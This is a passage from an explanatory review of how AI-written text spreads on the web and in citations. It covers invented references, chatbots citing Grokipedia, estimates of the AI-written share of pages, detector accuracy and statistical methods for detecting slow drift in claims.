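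A group can go wrong even if nobody double-counts. In an information cascade, each person sensibly follows the people before them, so their own evidence never reaches anyone else. Suppose readers judge a claim one after another, starting from even odds. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the first two readers accept the claim, a third whose own evidence points the other way should still accept it, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third verdict therefore adds no new evidence, and the fourth reader and everyone after face the same choice.

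If the first two readers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. Each pair is right together 49% of the time and wrong together 9% of the time, so the group ends up wrong in about 16% of cases (0.09/0.58). A majority vote based on a thousand readers' private evidence would almost never be wrong. Even agents that spotted every copy could fall into a cascade if they published only their conclusions. To prevent this, they would have to publish the evidence they had found themselves.

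### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references with a plausible title, authors and journal. A claim with an invented reference looks sourced from the day it is published, so it skips most of the steps by which an unsupported claim usually comes to look well sourced.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references to real works fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline, and attributed only the rise above it to made-up references.

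| Collection | Estimated share of references that were invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (published journal articles) | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few. This is worse for readers than a small number of wholly fake papers would be, because a paper with one invented reference among 40 real ones gives them little reason to be suspicious.

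Existing checks caught only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that researcher tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A well-known name probably makes a reference less likely to raise doubts.

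Counts from individual conferences are smaller, but they are based on specific references rather than a statistical excess. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

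These counts measure how often a claim starts out with false support, but not how often later writers copy an invented reference into their own work, which would be the next stage of laundering.

### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a pseudonymous Russian chemist questioned the phrase online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found it in several other papers, most by authors from Iran. He suggested that a faulty scan of a two-column article from 1959 had produced the phrase by joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other.

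*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) gives a second possible origin for "vegetative electron microscopy". The phrase may be a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The article also traces the phrase into AI training data. GPT-3 used it to complete passages from the old papers, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

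An author who saw the phrase in a chatbot's draft might reasonably have searched for it, found it in published papers and concluded that it was a standard term. The chatbot and the papers would have looked like separate confirmations, though both could have come from the same scanning error. Elsevier, a respected publisher, had also defended the phrase's use, according to a Retraction Watch report in the AI Incident Database.

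### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles the day after the launch and noted that many cite Wikipedia. So if a chatbot cites both encyclopedias for the same fact, the Grokipedia article may be a rewrite of the Wikipedia article and not an independent source.

In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The subjects included the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Claude's answers have also included material from Grokipedia.

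These subjects were obscure, so a model had few pages to choose from, and the results are weak evidence about typical use. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* describes Grokipedia as a minor source overall, though one that chatbots seemed to be citing more often. The marketing firm Ahrefs found it in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, but from a very large sample.

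Ammon News reprinted the Guardian's report of this story, and the technology site heise online summarised it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of news about AI incidents, and its summary is labelled "AI generated". All four reports rest on one set of test questions, though a reader could count them as separate sources, one of them from an international organisation. Ahrefs' data is the main independent evidence.

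Deliberate tests, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, show that baseless claims can reach chatbots' answers, but not how often accidental errors do.

### Do models notice when sources share an origin?

Models, like people, can give too much weight to repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. The documents were either separate web pages or paraphrases of a single page. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer 63.7% of the time with separate pages and 75.6% with paraphrases, and the other three models showed the same pattern. However, when the models did change their answers, they needed more paraphrases than separate pages to do so (an average of 2.2 compared with 1.4 for Gemini), so they did not treat the two as interchangeable.

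*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested whether models respond to the number of sources or to the number of times a text appears. It gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables of facts, one from a government and one from a social media user. The models tended to trust the government, but when the user's table appeared twice, their preference shifted towards the user by an average of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the second copy was attributed to a different user, and only 6 when both users were named above a single copy. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than adding a source.

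Those models had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, and the prompts didn't explain where each source had got its information. Models do much better when the origin is spelled out. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) presented two messages that relayed either the same original record or two separate ones. The difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a message had an effect of only 2 points, while a second original record had an effect of 59. But in scenarios that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, shared origin changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.

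A model can also recognise that two papers share an origin, yet still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real medical trials, which often produce several publications each. In one case, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main report of STRIVE, a migraine trial, and asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. In separate conversations, they gave it a later analysis of STRIVE and asked it to assess the evidence as a whole. It counted the analysis as independent confirmation five times out of five. The same happened with the other two treatments in the original test.

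Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking an answer and acting on the check. In logic problems, models that had correctly judged a suggested answer to be wrong still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Their results on repetition are more encouraging, because successive pieces of evidence had a smaller combined effect than their separate effects would imply.

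The obvious remedy is to tell models to count each source once. When Krishna and colleagues labelled each report with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial, in both cases they tried it went from making the error four times out of five to never making it. This is promising, but it covers only two medical questions, and results for other models were mixed.

Shao and colleagues show that telling models to count each source once can also make their answers worse. They gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. Counting each source once was correct if its three reports were copies, but it discarded good evidence if the reports erred independently. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse.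 Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse when the reports were independent, but they improved when the reports were copies.

The instruction also depends on the reports being grouped correctly. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed how records were grouped without changing their content. Presenting one source's records as if they came from separate sources increased their influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging records from separate sources reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. Correct grouping requires knowing which texts came from which, and records of source ancestry could show this.

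### Can AI tools check citations instead?

Language models, which can invent references, can also help find invented ones at a scale that no team of human editors could match. Zhao and colleagues' software matched 95.1% of references by comparing titles with two databases. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that weren't academic references and corrected badly extracted titles, which helped reduce the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final Google Scholar search resolved some of the rest. A journal could run a similar check on every submission.

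This is good evidence that software can estimate how common invented references are, but accusing a particular author requires more accuracy. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references, and its cautious manual check confirmed only 30 as invented. A low success rate is hard to avoid when invented references are rare. Suppose 0.39% of references are invented, and a tool catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of real ones. Out of 10,000 references, it would flag about 37 invented ones and 199 real ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Such a tool is useful for choosing which references a person should check, but it would be unfair to reject a paper automatically because of its flags.

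Checking whether a reference exists can also fail when other papers have already cited the fake. In the last step of their search, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms about obscure works, but an invented reference that several authors had copied from one another could also pass, so their count may leave out the fakes that have spread furthest.

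Whether a source exists is also the easiest thing to check. In the sleep example, every source exists and contains the claim, so a tool that only followed links would approve all of them. To catch the problem, it would have to judge whether the evidence is good, and models are less reliable at that. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that on marketing and public health questions, sources with impossible statistics influenced models about as much as sources with valid ones.

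A better tool would follow each citation back until it reached an observation or a claim with no source. GPT-5.5's perfect score at recognising independent trials suggests that current models could do much of this work if the tool had them identify origins as a separate step and then grouped the evidence by origin. The tool would still depend on writers having recorded their sources, and the blogger at the start of a laundering chain had no source to record.

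## Has drift appeared on the real web?

AI-written text is now common on the web and among the pages that chatbots cite, so there is plenty of opportunity for slow drift. New web pages have also become more positive in tone and somewhat more alike in meaning. Researchers have not shown that feedback between models and web pages caused those changes, or that the changes have altered what anyone believes.

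### How much of the web is AI-written?

Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI range from 10% to 50% for 2026, largely because researchers count different things. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training, and ran the text through a detector called Open Pangram. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, so the researchers also looked separately at pages published after its release in November 2022. Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and that those pages are not a random selection.

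Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected their estimates for the detectors' mistakes. They counted pages that AI had either written or edited. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole websites instead, and tried to exclude sites where people had written the text and used AI to polish it. They describe their figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from the newest models.

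For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 English articles through three detectors. The AI-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing. The detectors rarely labelled articles as mixed, and Graphite put every article into one of two groups, so the even split doesn't show how many articles combine the two.

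| Source | What it counts | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
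| He and Govindan | English websites whose prose is mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% |

The estimates of 10% and 33% for English pages differ even though both come from Common Crawl, a month apart, and both rely on Open Pangram. They differ partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which removed about 42% of the archive. If none of those pages counted as AI-written, including them would lower 33% to about 19%. Bestvater and colleagues also tested text that contained menus and other boilerplate, and unlike Visokay and colleagues, they didn't correct for AI-written pages that the detector missed. These two differences probably explain the rest of the gap.

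Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles was level, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of everything online was growing faster, by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since. Both can be right. If half of all new pages are AI-written, the total share keeps rising towards half as they replace older pages. But that rise should slow as the total approaches half, so AI writing has probably also spread quickly among pages that Graphite doesn't count. For example, the AI-written share of pages that combine English with another language grew by 2.7 points a year in the earlier period and 9.2 in the later one.

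AI-written text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many sites link to a domain and how well linked those sites are. The AI-written share was 12% in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the lowest, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains.

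This pattern partly protects an agent that relies on prominent sites. It protects an agent much less when the question is about a small town or an unusual product, because most of the relevant pages are likely to be in the lowest tiers. These subjects also have the fewest pages, so sampling drift is fastest for them.

### What do AI search engines cite?

For drift through retrieval, the share of AI-written text in what AI systems read matters more than the share on the whole web. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected the pages that several AI search engines cited and classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. For Microsoft's Copilot, the share was 27.8%. The 35 domains that supplied the most AI-generated pages accounted for only a quarter of them, so blocking a few notorious sites would remove little.

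The 16% figure has itself changed in retelling. A Chinese news item, Sina's *AI正在撕裂互联网，AI现在只能吃垃圾食品* (2026), says researchers at Northwestern University, where Allaham and Diakopoulos work, found that one in six websites visited by AI crawlers is AI-generated. But their figure describes pages that search engines cited, and crawlers visit far more pages. The item also says that AI has written more than half of new English articles since October 2025. The share had already reached about half early that year, and Graphite published its first study in October, so the item seems to give the study's publication date as the date of the change. Either a person or a model could have made these mistakes.

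Druck and Smith found a much higher share among ChatGPT's references. They collected references for the same questions in January and June 2026, and a detector classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January and 42.7% in June.

| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and comparisons | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Other open questions | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

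The mix of questions explains much of the difference from Allaham and Diakopoulos' result. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for rankings or comparisons, and marketers try hard to influence the answers to such questions. For the other questions, the January figure was not far above 16%. The share rose for both types, so the overall increase doesn't come from a change in the mix.

Graphite, where Druck and Smith work, also says that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT, citing a separate study. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 40% of ChatGPT's references are AI-generated, which is only somewhat lower than the share among new articles in general. The newer figures deserve more weight, at least for commercial questions.

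Ordinary search results contain AI-written sites too. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles in 2025, and for about two thirds of them, the top 20 results included at least one site with mostly AI-written prose. An AI summary may then favour such pages. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* examines Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm, and reports that the Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for search rank. AI authorship may not be the reason, since it made no difference in Druck and Smith's simulations once they adjusted for quality and for whether the model had written the page itself.

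### Have tone, uniformity and accuracy changed?

The most direct study of how AI writing has affected the web is *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), by Dolezal and colleagues. They drew 33 monthly samples of English websites from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end, about 35% of newly published sites were wholly or partly AI-generated. They then tested six common beliefs about AI's effects by checking whether each supposed effect rose or fell with that share.

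| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | Supported (ρ = 0.47, p = 0.004) |
| Tone becomes more positive | Supported (ρ = 0.56) |
| Factual errors become more common | Not supported (ρ = −0.19, p = 0.27) |
| Individual writing styles disappear | Not supported |
| Pages link less to other sites | Not supported |
| Text carries less information for its length | Not supported |

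Here ρ is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if two series don't move together. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, AI-written pages scored 107% higher for positive sentiment than human-written ones. If AI-written pages make up 35% of new pages, the average score of new pages will rise by about 37%, even if human writers keep the same tone.

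The change in uniformity is small in absolute terms. AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages, but the scores were 0.070 and 0.053, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Most pairs of web pages have almost nothing in common, whoever wrote them. With 35% of pages AI-written, the average similarity of all pairs would rise by about 4% if mixed pairs (one AI-written page and one human-written) were only as similar as human-written pairs. It would rise by about 12% if the similarity of mixed pairs were halfway between 0.053 and 0.070. Some of the difference between AI-written and human-written pages might also reflect subject matter, if people use AI more for certain kinds of page.

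Both changes could occur without a feedback loop, since a single generation of models that write cheerfully and resemble one another would produce them even if no model ever read another's output. If feedback were adding to the effect, AI-written pages should keep growing more alike after their share of new pages had levelled off. Graphite's figures suggest that this share levelled off for English articles in early 2025, just when Dolezal and colleagues' samples end. The Decoder reports that the team is working with the Internet Archive on continuous monitoring, which could provide the later data needed. Even with those data, the effect of a new model with a different style could be mistaken for feedback.

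The result on factual errors has the weakest evidence. GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five checkable claims per page, and 50 people compared them with outside sources. Each person checked five pages, so the test covered roughly 250, while the full study drew on about 10,000 web addresses every month. If the pages were spread evenly, each month had fewer than eight, and a single page with many errors could move a month's error rate more than a real change in the web would.

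The test also counted only claims that the checkers could clearly refute. "The drug is generally safe", the last page in the invented drug example, would probably have passed. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI could be increasing the number of claims nobody can check. The result is some evidence against a dramatic rise in plain falsehoods, but we can learn very little from it about lost qualifications or misplaced confidence.

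Public opinion is no better as a guide, because it can't replace a measurement of the pages themselves. In the researchers' survey of 853 US adults, 75% leaned towards agreeing that they were seeing factual errors more often as AI content spread, and 83% thought that individual writing styles were giving way to a generic AI voice. People who rarely used AI were more likely to believe in harmful effects than regular users. These beliefs may affect how much people trust the web.

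### Why does a correlation over time prove so little?

The AI-written share rose throughout the period, so anything else that rose steadily will correlate with it. If the Internet Archive had captured more online shops and fewer personal blogs each year, the sampled pages would have become more cheerful even if AI had no effect. Such a trend could also hide a real effect. Errors from AI might have increased while errors from another source declined, leaving the total unchanged.

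Ordinary p-values also assume that the months are independent. Neighbouring months resemble each other, so 33 months contain less information than 33 independent observations, and a p-value of 0.004 probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

Much stronger evidence comes from comparing places that received the same tool at different times. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined 361,635 petitions on Change.org, which offered an AI drafting tool in the United States, Britain and Canada before Australia. In the last week before Australians gained access, a classifier labelled 67.9% of petitions written with access to the tool as AI-generated, compared with 27.7% of Australian petitions. A worldwide rise in ChatGPT use should have affected Australia too, so the tool probably accounts for most of the 40-point gap.

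According to the study's title, the tool changed the petitions but not how well they did. Text can evidently change a lot without a matching change in what readers do, which is a reason not to infer a shift in belief from a shift in tone. However, the study followed one platform, and a petition's success is a rough measure of influence.

### AI's favourite words

Bestvater and colleagues also counted punctuation and phrases that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry". They included only pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their main comparison, between early 2023 and 2026, makes some of the changes look steadier than the late 2023 figures show they were.

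| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

About two thirds of the rise in AI-typical vocabulary happened between the first and second halves of 2023, when AI-written pages were still uncommon. The earliest samples could have included very few pages that were both dated and newer than ChatGPT, so that starting point may be unreliable. The vocabulary peaked at 28.2 in late 2025, then fell slightly. Em dashes are better evidence, because nearly all of their increase came after 2024, as AI-written pages became common.

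These counts combine human and AI writing, so they don't show that people have changed their habits. Suppose human writers still used 4.2 em dashes per 10,000 words in 2026 and AI wrote 35% of the text. AI-written pages would then need about 24 per 10,000 words to produce the observed average. That seems possible for models known for using em dashes often, in which case the average could have risen without people using more of them.

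Speech is a better test of people's own vocabulary than writing, because most people don't talk from a chatbot's draft. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words associated with ChatGPT more often after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so the study doesn't fully separate their vocabulary from the model's. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) looks for the same kind of change in journalism, where the problem is greater because readers can't tell from an article whether a reporter has adopted a word or pasted it from a chatbot.

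If people have adopted these words, models have influenced human language, and later models will learn from that influenced text even if AI-written pages are removed from their training data. But vocabulary is evidence of contact with AI writing, not of a change in belief, since someone can start saying "delve" without changing their mind about anything.

### What would a closed loop look like?

The strongest evidence for feedback would be a claim that researchers could trace from a model's output to a published page, and from that page to a later model's answer. None of these web studies traces a claim through both steps, and none compares readers' beliefs or models' answers before and after.

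To show that a claim passed from one model to another through a web page, a researcher would need evidence for each step. The first is a dated record of the earlier model producing the claim before it appeared anywhere else online. The second is a draft or edit history showing that the page's author took the claim from that output. The researcher would then need to show that the later model repeated the claim because of the page, for instance by asking it the same question with the page and its copies removed from the retrieved sources. If the later model learned the claim in training instead, the test would require a comparable model trained without those pages, which is far more expensive.

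Odd mistakes are the best claims for tracing how information is copied. Two writers are unlikely to invent "Brazilian aardvark" independently, whereas a common opinion about a drug could have many sources. Most slow drift consists of small changes of emphasis, so the claims most useful for proving a loop are not typical of it.

Some known cases come close to showing drift on the real web. Perplexity reported a Google update that did not exist and cited AI-written blog posts, but a person could have put the false claim in the prompt for those posts. GPT-3 picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from published papers, but nobody has documented an author copying it from a chatbot into a newer paper.

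A fully traced case would prove that the route works outside a simulation. To learn whether it is gradually changing the web as a whole, researchers would have to track a large sample of ordinary claims and check whether they shifted in a consistent direction while the evidence stayed the same.

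## How could a slow drift be detected?

Slow drift is hard to detect because each month's change is much smaller than the noise in that month's measurements. Researchers can find it by comparing new text with text from years earlier, as long as the questions and the scoring method stay the same. Even then, they need further comparisons to rule out new evidence, a model update or a covert campaign as the cause.

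### Why monthly checks find nothing

Suppose half of all AI answers about a drug are reassuring, and the share grows by 0.2 percentage points a month. A researcher samples 1,000 answers every month. The difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the real change from one month to the next is less than a tenth of that. Detecting the monthly change reliably would take a sample of about a million answers a month.

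A researcher who compares a sample with a baseline from 24 months earlier is trying to detect a change of 4.8 points, a little over two standard errors. This gives a 57% chance of a statistically significant result, or just over 80% if the baseline contains 10,000 answers. Fitting a straight line through all 25 monthly samples is even more likely to detect the drift, because the expected slope is about 4.6 standard errors from zero.

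Stronger evidence matters because nobody knows in advance which framing will drift, so many have to be tracked. Someone who tracked 1,000 framings and accepted a 5% false alarm rate for each would get about 50 alarms even if nothing had changed.

The scoring method can also drift. Suppose an AI model rates the answers for tone, and its developer updates it using newer, more reassuring text. The new version may rate as neutral what the old one rated as reassuring, which would hide the trend. The researcher can check for this by scoring the saved answers again, since any change in their scores must come from the scorer. A model that the researcher can store and run unchanged is safer, but it may stop working on new kinds of text, as has happened with AI-text detectors.

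### Can software tell who wrote a text?

The best commercial AI-text detectors make few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. In a smaller test for *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero both classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts correctly.

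Edited text is much harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors on 642 academic abstracts and on versions that a Gemini model had rewritten or written from scratch. The ranges in the table cover abstracts from 2013–15 and 2023–25.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
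| Abstracts that the model rewrote to improve the prose | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts that the model wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| All the model's versions, after a tool for evading detectors had rewritten them | 2–3% | 4% |

Open detectors, by contrast, often missed rewritten text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, set the detectors to flag 1% of human text wrongly. The two best then caught 91% and 94% of text that models had written directly, but only 31% and 15% of human text that models had rewritten. An estimate of how much text is "AI-written" therefore depends heavily on how the detector treats edited work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) similarly found that false positives on essays from before ChatGPT were rare when only the label "AI" counted, but more common when "mixed" counted too.

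Detectors also become outdated. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Measuring AI writing over several years therefore requires a detector that works on the models of every period. A single detector trained on all 23 versions caught most rewrites, but missed a third of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest.

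A perfect detector would still show only who chose the words. It could not show whether "two of 400" had become "generally safe".

### Estimating a share for a whole collection

Researchers can correct for a detector's mistakes if they want only the AI-written share of a collection and don't need to judge each document. The correction is

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

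If a detector flags 40% of pages, catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 43%. If newer models reduce the catch rate to 70% while the true share stays the same, the detector will flag only 31% of pages. A researcher who still assumes a 90% catch rate will then estimate the share at 33%, so AI writing will seem to have fallen by ten points.

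Visokay and colleagues estimated false positive rates from web pages collected before 2022, when very little text was AI-written, and catch rates from test sets of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, which was important because one of their detectors, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the AI text in a non-English test.

Another method estimates the share of AI-written text from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. In a collection where it appears in 2% of sentences, about a quarter of them are probably AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a version that combines many words and finds the AI share that makes the whole collection most probable. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies the same approach to publications from 2021 as a placebo test.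 ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the estimate should be close to zero, and a high figure would reveal an error in the method. The study also makes separate estimates for each country and field, since some groups may have used supposedly AI-like words all along.

### Screening text before training

An AI developer could compare a new collection of text with text from before chatbots, without trying to identify individual AI-written pages. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that measures the variety of the vocabulary, the supply of rare word sequences, and how much several small language models' scores for the text's predictability differ. The tool combines these measurements into a single number for how far the new text is from the older text. It assumes that nobody is trying to fool it, so it is better suited to detecting drift than attacks.

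The main practical lesson is to base the alarm threshold on a larger set of documents, separate from those that define normal text. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean collections. When they set the threshold using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the tool flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic collections. When they used 100 separate documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every field tested.

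There is little evidence that the tool would help a real developer. In a small test with crude, repetitive contamination, vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination slightly better than the combined score did. The researchers did not test text that had passed through several generations of models. Removing suspicious text didn't improve the model they trained, because the contamination hadn't harmed it. Removing too much also deleted useful facts. The tool would probably miss a well-written page that had only lost its caveats.

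### Counting different claims

A collection can keep a rich vocabulary while its pages all come to say the same thing, so some researchers count claims instead of words. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If group i contains a fraction pᵢ of the claims, the diversity score is

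D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score falls to 1.8.

Newer models generally scored higher for diversity than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that AI answers are steadily narrowing. But even GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the top Google results on the same topics. Retrieval made answers more diverse, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the retrieved pages.

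This score measures variety, so it would not change if every page replaced "two of 400" with "generally safe". It also counts a false claim the same as a true one. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoid the second problem in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* by measuring how many of the known valid answers a model gives. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. An accuracy test would not have detected this lack of variety, because every answer was correct.

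### Asking agents the same questions again

Researchers can check whether an agent's opinions are drifting by giving it the same questionnaire before and after it does some work. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with political questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading long political texts, while GPT-5 changed 1.7% after doing its own research. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to arguments, and others may have happened even if the model had read nothing.

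Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, show why such tests need a control group. They gave groups of ten agents a range of views on electric car subsidies and surveyed them over 20 rounds. The spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when they discussed the issue, but it fell to 0.14 when they only answered the survey repeatedly, so the drop with discussion was not evidence of peer influence. With GPT-4.1, the spread fell to 0.34 with discussion and rose to 0.60 without it, so a before-and-after comparison would have understated the effect of discussion.

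A shift could also be random variation between answers. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this by saving the agents' states after they had interacted and repeating a personality questionnaire with the randomness turned off, and the shift remained.

None of these tests separates drift from a sensible change of mind. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) addresses that problem with 2,400 series of conversations in which a user's views sometimes change because of new evidence. After each conversation, a model estimates what the user believes. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the share of conversations without new evidence in which it does. With access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o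 scored 0.42.

However, because the score is the difference between two rates, models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that updates in 90% of conversations with evidence and 50% of those without scores 0.4, as does one that updates in 40% of conversations with evidence and none without. The benchmark also tests older models, and it measures their view of a user, not their own beliefs or the content of a commons. The same comparison would still be useful for web pages. Researchers could measure how much the wording changes on subjects with new evidence and on subjects without it, and report both figures.

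### Following messages and claims

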